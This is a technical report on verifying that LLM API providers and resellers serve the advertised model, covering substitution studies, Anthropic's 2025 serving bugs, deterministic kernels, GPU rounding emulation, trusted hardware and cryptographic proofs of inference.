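In a study that first appeared in May 2026, Fang and colleagues used their obscure factual questions to compare resellers, also called relays, with the official services. They reported detailed results for 28 endpoints on six platforms and flagged seven of them: four for Claude Opus 4.6, two for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one for GLM-4.7. They flagged none of the 13 endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

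The evidence is weaker in some of the seven cases than in others. The official Opus service disagreed with its own recorded answers on 4.3 percent of questions. Two of the flagged Opus endpoints disagreed on 8.2 and 9.0 percent, which Fang and colleagues mark as close to the threshold. Their test allows a false-alarm rate of up to 5 percent, so 28 honest endpoints could produce one or two flags by chance.

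Platform 5's results are much harder to excuse. Its Opus and Sonnet endpoints disagreed with the official answers on 47.9 and 43.8 percent of questions, respectively. When Fang and colleagues compared different models on such questions, disagreement ranged from about 21 to 56 percent, so these two endpoints differed from the official ones about as much as different models differ from each other.

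Platform 1's rates were 19.7 percent for Opus and 13.4 percent for Sonnet. If substituting the model on every request would give Platform 1 rates like Platform 5's, its actual rates would correspond to substitution on about 35 percent of Opus requests and 28 percent of Sonnet requests. Using a closely related substitute for every request could also produce these rates.

Prices provide some evidence about motive. Seven platforms sold both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet in a cheap tier and a more expensive one. Fang and colleagues flagged the cheap tier of Opus on five platforms and the expensive tier on one. For Sonnet, they flagged two cheap tiers and one expensive tier. There is no reason to expect rounding to vary with price. A cheap tier might use a different route with its own hidden instructions, which could change the results, but the method raised no false alarms in 30 trials with varied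 instructions and settings.

Fang and colleagues still say that independent evidence is needed to establish the cause. They also anonymised the platforms, which protects any honest ones but means that customers can't avoid the bad ones and operators can't respond publicly.

Two studies from October 2026 focus on making such tests more reliable. *API-TAIL* collected 143,955 replies and found low alarm rates on the 26 services it classed as honest. This is mildly reassuring about the market, since a service that replaced a tenth of its replies with an easily detected model would have set off the alarm far more often. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* tests a method for relays in a controlled setting. Its substitution test defines a false alarm as flagging the right model under the reference's own settings, so even with a low false-alarm rate, the test could still flag an honest relay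 that adds its own instructions.

### Would these checks have noticed Anthropic's faults?

In early August 2025, users of Claude began complaining that its replies had become worse. Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. It then found three separate faults. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, dates the fixes to 12 September or earlier.

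One of the three bugs was the routing fault, which at its worst affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the second bug put odd characters or broken code into some replies, and the third made the system choose lower-quality output too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points to the difficulty of running the service on three hardware platforms.

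An outside auditor could not have used Token-DiFR, because Claude's weights are secret. Comparing a relay with Anthropic's official service would not have helped either, because the fault was in the official service. The auditor would have needed answers recorded before August for comparison.

Gao and colleagues' test can compare a service's current replies with its earlier ones, but when a fault affects only a share c of replies, the test needs roughly 1/c² times as many as it would if the fault affected all of them. That is about 39 times as many when 16 percent of replies are affected, and more than 15,000 times as many at the routing fault's initial 0.8 percent.

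Checks with border inputs would also have missed the routing fault if it had affected requests at random. Suppose a prompt normally produces two answers equally often, and the faulty servers always return the same one. With three answers a day, the average distance from the original mix of answers would rise only from 0.25 to 0.256, far below the 0.5 that Chauvin and colleagues treat as a change.

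The fault kept affecting the same customers, so an auditor would have done better to test from more accounts than to send more requests from each. If 16 percent of accounts were affected, a sample of 18 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected account. If 0.8 percent were affected, the auditor would need 373 accounts for the same chance. The auditor could then detect the fault only if the wrong servers gave noticeably different answers.

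The odd characters were the easiest fault to detect. Karvonen and colleagues mention Thai and Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. A model that is working properly almost never produces these, so the honest failure rate q is close to zero and a single failure is strong evidence of a fault. If one reply in 1,000 contained such characters, checking about 3,000 replies would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

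Anthropic has the weights, so it could have used Token-DiFR itself. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, simulated a fault in which the software ignored the logits for 1 percent of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores did not reveal the fault, but counting only the most extreme scores separated faulty from honest batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

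### Four explanations for a failed check

A failed check may reflect numerical variation, an undisclosed setting, a fault or deliberate substitution of another model. By Anthropic's account, for example, an auditor who saw the effects of its routing fault and accused it of running a cheaper model to save money would have been wrong.

Numerical variation is the easiest explanation to test. The auditor can see whether the unexpected tokens were nearly tied with the expected ones, or repeat the check on other GPUs and software. If honest copies fail in the same way, the failure is no evidence of cheating. Among the surveys above, rounding could most plausibly account for the unexplained changes in border inputs, since the other tests were either too coarse to detect rounding differences or allowed for them.

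An undisclosed setting affects nearly every reply in a consistent way, and the auditor can often reproduce it. The mismatch may disappear when the auditor runs the reference with an older template, a lower temperature or 8-bit weights. A match supports the explanation but doesn't necessarily clear the provider. If 8-bit weights reproduce the replies, a customer who paid for 16-bit weights has a complaint. When several unrelated vendors fail in the same way, as with the invalid tool calls, shared software is a likely cause.

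Faults tend to begin suddenly, often after an update, and can produce output that a competent cheaper model would not. The best evidence of a fault is a mechanism that others can reproduce. Anyone can run the old and corrected templates for Kimi K2 and compare the results, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's explanation largely on trust. A problem that disappears after a complaint could have been a fault, but a cheating provider would probably also stop when caught.

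To show that a substitution took place, the auditor should send the same traps to likely substitutes and look for a match. Even if there is one, the reason for the substitution may be misconfiguration, cost control or misrepresentation, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Intent is more likely if mismatches are concentrated in the cheapest tiers, or if known auditors consistently get better answers than new accounts sending the same requests.

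The most decisive evidence is usually in the provider's own records. Routing logs would show which model handled each request and when someone changed the routing rule. A relay that forwarded its customers' requests to Anthropic should also have invoices for roughly as many tokens as it sold.

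## Can the numerical variation be removed or reproduced, so that exact matching works?

If honest machines always returned the numbers the auditor expected, a single mismatch would show that a provider had not run the model as promised. Audits would also need fewer traps. In the earlier example with a 2 percent honest failure rate, the auditor needed about 100 traps to catch a provider that substituted a fifth of its answers, when half of the substitutes failed the check. If honest answers never failed and the auditor compared raw scores, which almost any alteration changes, 14 traps would be enough.

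Exact matching can work if the provider runs the model so that its numbers come out the same every time, or if the auditor works out exactly how the provider's machines rounded. Neither approach works if the variation is random.

### Is the variation random?

Variation is random if a machine can return different results for exactly the same work. It is repeatable if the results always agree when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. An outside auditor can't see those conditions, so the two kinds look alike, but the auditor can reproduce only the repeatable kind.

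Nearly all of the variation seems to be reproducible. In 2025 Naci Cankaya, a researcher on AI verification, ran models in dozens of set-ups. According to the summary, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, almost all of the set-ups gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever the settings stayed fixed. Cankaya's paper *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (June 2026) extends this to more number formats and more models, including mixture-of-experts models spread over several GPUs.

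The exceptions in Cankaya's tests all came from atomic addition, in which a GPU's cores add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Some models with weights stored as integers used a kernel that works this way. When Cankaya switched Qwen3-8B to a different kernel for the same compressed weights, its results became repeatable.

Other researchers have found more exceptions. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU, alone in the batch and with greedy decoding. Four runs with the default attention software produced two or three different texts. In one case, a logit at the 280th token moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step BF16 allows at that size, and a different token then had the highest logit. The texts became identical when Qi and colleagues turned that software off. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026),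 in *EigenAI*, traced some of their unexplained differences to faulty memory and addressed them by requiring error-correcting memory. Repeatability is common, but an auditor should test for it before relying on it.

### Fixing the order of addition

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. In 2025, Thinking Machines published batch-invariant kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers.

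Matrix multiplication is fairly simple to fix. The software uses one kernel configuration for every batch size, even where another would be faster. Attention, the operation in which a new token draws on the earlier ones, is harder because a GPU working on a long conversation has to split the sum among its cores to keep them busy. Ordinary software chooses the number of pieces and divides the text evenly, so it might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another. The batch-invariant version keeps the piece size constant. If that size is 256, it always splits 1,000 tokens into three full pieces and one of 232. For the third operation, which rescales the model's internal numbers, the software computes each sum on a single core.

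With these kernels, the prompt about Richard Feynman that had produced 80 different texts gave the same text all 1,000 times. But they also slowed the server. In a separate test, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each, which took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for a deterministic mode in the serving program SGLang, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

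Those tests used small models on one GPU, and the slowdown can be much greater for large models on several. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s in November 2026. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

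Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It relies on many fast kernels already being batch-invariant. Results can still vary because the serving software chooses the kernel and its settings according to the batch. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects that choice and fixes them in advance, but the best values depend on the traffic. When Xin and colleagues tuned Detent for short chats and then sent it long documents, it took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right tuning.

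To measure what an auditor gains, they also gave ordinary SGLang 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the wording of 60 percent of the replies and the final answer to 33 problems, or 2.5 percent. Detent's replies did not change with the load, but they could change with its settings, so an auditor would also need to know those settings.

A provider can also keep the shape of the batch constant without changing the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding the batch so that the model always processes the same number of requests while it generates text. BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues, also pads each prompt to fill a row of fixed width. BlockLock's response time was 0.5 to 0.8 percent longer than that of ordinary batching in PyTorch, and it was 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The reply can still change if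 the provider chooses a different batch size or row width.

BlockLock can limit this protection to the requests that need it, and so can *LLM-42* (2026), which generates text at full speed and then checks and corrects the tokens of selected requests. This selectivity helps because, in one test with ordinary batch-invariant kernels, a single request that needed reproducible output cut the speed of an entire batch of 11 by 56 percent. But it is a bad option for an audit. If few customers ask for reproducible replies, a request for one is probably a trap, and the provider can answer just those requests with the promised model. Exact matching is much safer if the provider makes every reply reproducible.

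### What a fixed order does not fix

Batch invariance removes the effect of server load, but results still depend on the machine. Alves and colleagues at Eigen Labs built a service that fixes the GPU type, driver, software and random seed for each request so that outputs can be matched exactly. Anyone who doubts a reply can have others rerun the request and compare the bytes. If the bytes differ, the provider loses its deposit.

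Across 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, every result matched. When Alves and colleagues compared an H100 with an A100, none did. They compared the logits as well as the text, and the logits differed by only about 0.0000001, so most of the texts may well have been the same. A rule that requires identical bytes would still wrongly flag every honest provider that used the other GPU.

Ten thousand matches also give limited support for taking a provider's deposit after a single mismatch. Even if the runs were independent, they would show only that an honest provider probably fails fewer than three in 10,000 checks. The runs repeated the same 1,000 prompts on the same two machines, so the upper bound should be higher. Rerunning the request on a third machine before imposing a penalty would be sensible.

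Some kernels described in *CoRun* also give the same result however many GPUs share the model, because they use one fixed tree of additions both within and between GPUs. Matching results across different generations of GPU is harder, because part of the order of additions is built into the chip.

### Recomputing a GPU's arithmetic

An auditor who can't make the provider change its software can try to imitate its rounding. The main obstacle is the undocumented arithmetic in the GPU's matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores.

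*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) used carefully chosen sums to work out how the chips add numbers. To find how many digits a chip keeps, it had the chip add 1, −1 and a tiny number. The exact total is the tiny number, but the chip returns zero if that number is too small for it to keep alongside the 1. The test finds this limit by shrinking the number step by step until the chip returns zero.

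Badash and colleagues found the order of addition in a similar way. Suppose a few products are huge but cancel out, and the rest are tiny. The tiny products remain in the sum if the chip adds the huge ones together first, but any tiny product added while the total is still huge is lost. They tried this with every group of products and compared each result with what the chip returned when the group was zero.

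The tests showed that A100-generation chips add the running total and the first eight products in one step, and then add the next eight. H100-generation chips add all 16 products at once and keep one more bit during the addition. Both cut off the digits that don't fit instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Badash and colleagues then wrote a program that follows these rules on an ordinary processor. In tests covering three GPU generations and three number formats, it exactly reproduced all 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. They have not yet built it into a complete language model.

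The program is slow. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. Processing 1,000 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model takes roughly as much arithmetic as 116 of these multiplications, so it would take about an hour and a half. That is too slow for checking every reply, but it is practical for traps, because a 50-token trap would take about five minutes and the auditor would have to compute it only once for each set-up.

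### Emulating the whole model

Matrix multiplication is most, but not all, of a language model's computation. Cankaya's emulator also imitates the parts of the GPU that calculate exponentials and square roots, whose results can differ slightly from correctly rounded ones. For exponentials, Cankaya fed the GPU every possible 32-bit input and stored the outputs in a four-gigabyte table.

The emulator must also add the numbers in the same order as the provider's software. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, picks a kernel according to the shape of the matrices, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its choices. Cankaya therefore queried the library for the kernel it would use for each shape and catalogued the results.

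Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. It reproduced every number in the feed-forward block, one of the model's two main kinds of block, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. On the A100 it also reproduced the attention block and a run through the complete model. This was a strict test, since a single wrong rounding would have shown up. But nobody has yet shown the same for a complete model on the other GPUs, or for a mixture-of-experts model, which many providers now serve.

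The emulator failed in one case, a 100-token input on the H100. cuBLAS selected a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not cover, and 38 percent of the numbers in one step came out different. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens. This is a problem for auditors because the traps that work best under ordinary conditions are short.

A long prompt with a one-word answer might be a better trap. Cankaya found that batch size did not affect how a model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The same pass over the prompt also produces the first word of the reply, so the auditor might not need to know the batch size. This might not hold on servers that split long prompts into pieces or mix them with other work, so the auditor would have to test it on the software the provider uses.

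Cankaya argues that monitoring a large service by emulation would take a manageable amount of computing. Checking 3,200 randomly chosen requests a day would give about a 96 percent chance of catching a provider that misreports one request in a thousand. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and requests of 6,000 tokens, Cankaya estimates that the basic arithmetic for these checks would occupy three large server processors, and that emulation would need at least ten times as many. At the speed Badash and colleagues measured, the same work would need roughly 15,000 M4 Pros. Their program was a first version, and a server processor is much faster than an M4 Pro, but someone still has to write an emulator that comes close to Cankaya's estimate.

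### What the provider would have to disclose

To reproduce a reply exactly, the auditor needs to know the type of GPU, the exact weights in the number format the provider uses, how the provider divides the model among its GPUs, the versions of all relevant software, including any custom kernels, and the batch size at each step. The batch size is a single number per step, so recording it adds almost no overhead. If the server reads some prompts while generating replies to others, the provider must also record which requests were at which stage and how long each was.

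The provider does not have to reveal what other customers wrote. In Cankaya's experiments, the result depended on the number and length of the other requests in a batch, but never on their content. This finding would not hold for the mixture-of-experts models described earlier that limit how many tokens an expert can take.

An ordinary customer usually gets none of this information with a reply. Some of it may also be commercially sensitive, since providers compete partly on fast custom kernels. Emulation therefore suits a formal inspection, or a contract that requires the provider to keep records, much better than it suits a customer who can only send queries.

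### Rounding errors as a signature

Rounding errors would often reveal that a provider had lied about its set-up. If it claims to have used an H100 but actually used an A100, the auditor's recomputation will not match the provider's output. Cankaya therefore argues that rounding errors can serve as a signature of the hardware and software that produced a reply.

The signature identifies a family of chips. Different versions of the A100 gave identical results, and the H100 matched the newer H200, but the A100, A40, L40S and H100 all differed from one another. A provider could therefore swap an H200 for an H100 without changing the signature, though customers would have little reason to object.

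How much the signature reveals also depends on whether the auditor can match the hardware. Cankaya recomputed results from one type of GPU on another, and divided the difference caused by a wrong setting by the difference caused by the hardware alone. A ratio near 1 means that hardware differences hide the wrong setting:

| Setting that differed | While reading a prompt | While generating text |
|---|---|---|
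| Method of 4-bit compression | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing the model | 0.90 | not tested |

So an auditor with the wrong GPU can still tell two kinds of 4-bit compression apart, but needs the right GPU or an exact emulation of it to check the batch size.

The auditor also has to check the model's internal numbers, because rounding rarely changes the text and a false claim about batch size would usually pass a comparison of the text alone. Cankaya suggests that the provider record a hash, a short code computed from those numbers at the last token. If any of them changes, the hash almost certainly changes too.

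An exact record of this kind could reveal when a provider has faked the activation fingerprints described earlier by running a small model's finished text through the promised model. Processing a text in one pass usually produces different rounding from generating it token by token, so the hash would not match unless the provider also imitated the slower process and so lost the saving.

Batch-invariant kernels weaken this signature. Cankaya points out that nobody can infer the batch size from numbers it doesn't affect. Detent also removes the difference between reading and generating, and Xin and colleagues used this to reproduce a model's log probabilities exactly when training it on its own replies. An auditor of such a service would have to check the tokens themselves. With greedy decoding or a known seed, a single token that the promised model would not have produced is enough to show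 that something else generated the reply.

### Keeping it exact through updates

Exact matching fails if any component of the system starts giving results that vary between runs, or that are consistent but differ from earlier ones. A provider has to prevent both through every update to its drivers, libraries, serving software and kernels, some of which come from companies that don't publish their code. A test with a tolerance can accept a small change in rounding, but an exact test would flag it as cheating.

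Updating Nvidia's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100 in Cankaya's tests, but updating from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 percent because the newer library used different kernels. The auditor can't tell from the version number whether an update will change the results.

Turning on a deterministic mode is not enough either. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode with random sampling and fixed seeds. The replies were repeatable when every request in the batch used the same kind of sampling, but they changed in all 20 tests where another request used a different kind.

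The auditor's main burden is keeping copies of the provider's set-ups. If a provider uses three types of GPU and updates its software every two weeks, the auditor has to be able to recreate 78 set-ups to check a year of replies. That is manageable for one cooperative provider with good records, but it would be a huge amount of work for a survey of 30 providers, where a test with a tolerance would be more practical.

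This objection is weaker for inference than it might seem, because providers have their own reasons to want repeatable results. Training a model on its own replies can fail when the training and serving software compute different probabilities for the same reply. Cankaya cites a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that describes batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and reports almost no overhead. If more developers release such kernels with their weights, auditors will get exact matching without having to ask for it.

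### Trusted hardware

Some methods avoid comparing answers. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip, designed so that even the machine's owner can't see or alter what runs inside it. When a program starts there, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor who knows the approved program's hash can check the signature from anywhere. This process is called remote attestation.

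Hardware attestation removes the need for secret traps, because the evidence covers every reply the protected program signs and the provider gains nothing by recognising an audit. Rounding doesn't matter, because the auditor checks which program and weights the machine loaded and doesn't compare numerical outputs. Attestation can also work for closed models, if someone the customer trusts has inspected the weights and published their hash.

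In return, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the strength of the protection. The provider has physical possession of the machine, so it can try to break the protection. Alves and colleagues, who use protected environments to rerun disputed requests without exposing customers' text, assume that the protection holds. A signature also covers only the machine that made it. A provider could show the auditor a certificate from one machine and answer customers from another, unless each reply carries a signature that only the approved program can produce.

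Trusted hardware and exact matching can work together. Cankaya ran the emulator's tests on an H100 with protected mode on and got the same result as with it off, including the mismatch at 100 tokens. An auditor who doubts the manufacturer could therefore recompute a sample of the replies.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs, such as a closed model's weights. The provider first publishes a code that commits it to those weights. Each proof then shows that a particular reply was computed from those weights, and the customer can check the proof quickly without running the model.

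This removes two weaknesses of traps. The auditor doesn't need a reference copy, and the provider can't produce a valid proof for a reply from a different model, however similar. The customer has to trust only the mathematics and the original commitment. The commitment shows that the provider used the same weights every time, but someone still has to establish that they were the advertised ones.

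*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead of cryptographic proofs at 1,000 times the original computation or more. It cites a system that takes around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving a million replies would take about 28 years of machine time. Proving a random sample of 1,000, chosen after the replies had arrived, would take a little over ten days.

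Rounding is also a problem for proof systems. A proof system needs an exact definition of the computation, so the provider has to run the model in an agreed arithmetic with an agreed order of addition. If the provider's GPUs round differently, the proof will cover a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the reply.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much cheaper check that gives up some certainty. The provider commits to the activation of every neuron in the network. The auditor picks one output neuron at random and checks that its activation follows from those of the neurons that feed into it,

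aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and φ is a fixed function. The auditor then picks one of those feeding neurons at random, checks it in the same way, and continues until the path reaches the input.

Following a whole path matters because two models given the same input may differ noticeably only in their later layers. A check on one random neuron would often land in an early layer and pass. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the customer's input, which the provider can't change.

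This reduces the provider's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the check caught every model that behaved very differently from the promised one, and several attempts to forge the activations failed. The check is not guaranteed to catch a lightly compressed copy, because its activations would be close to the right ones throughout. The basic version also reveals some of the model's internal values to the auditor, so a developer that keeps its weights secret would need to add the zero-knowledge protection back, which adds work.
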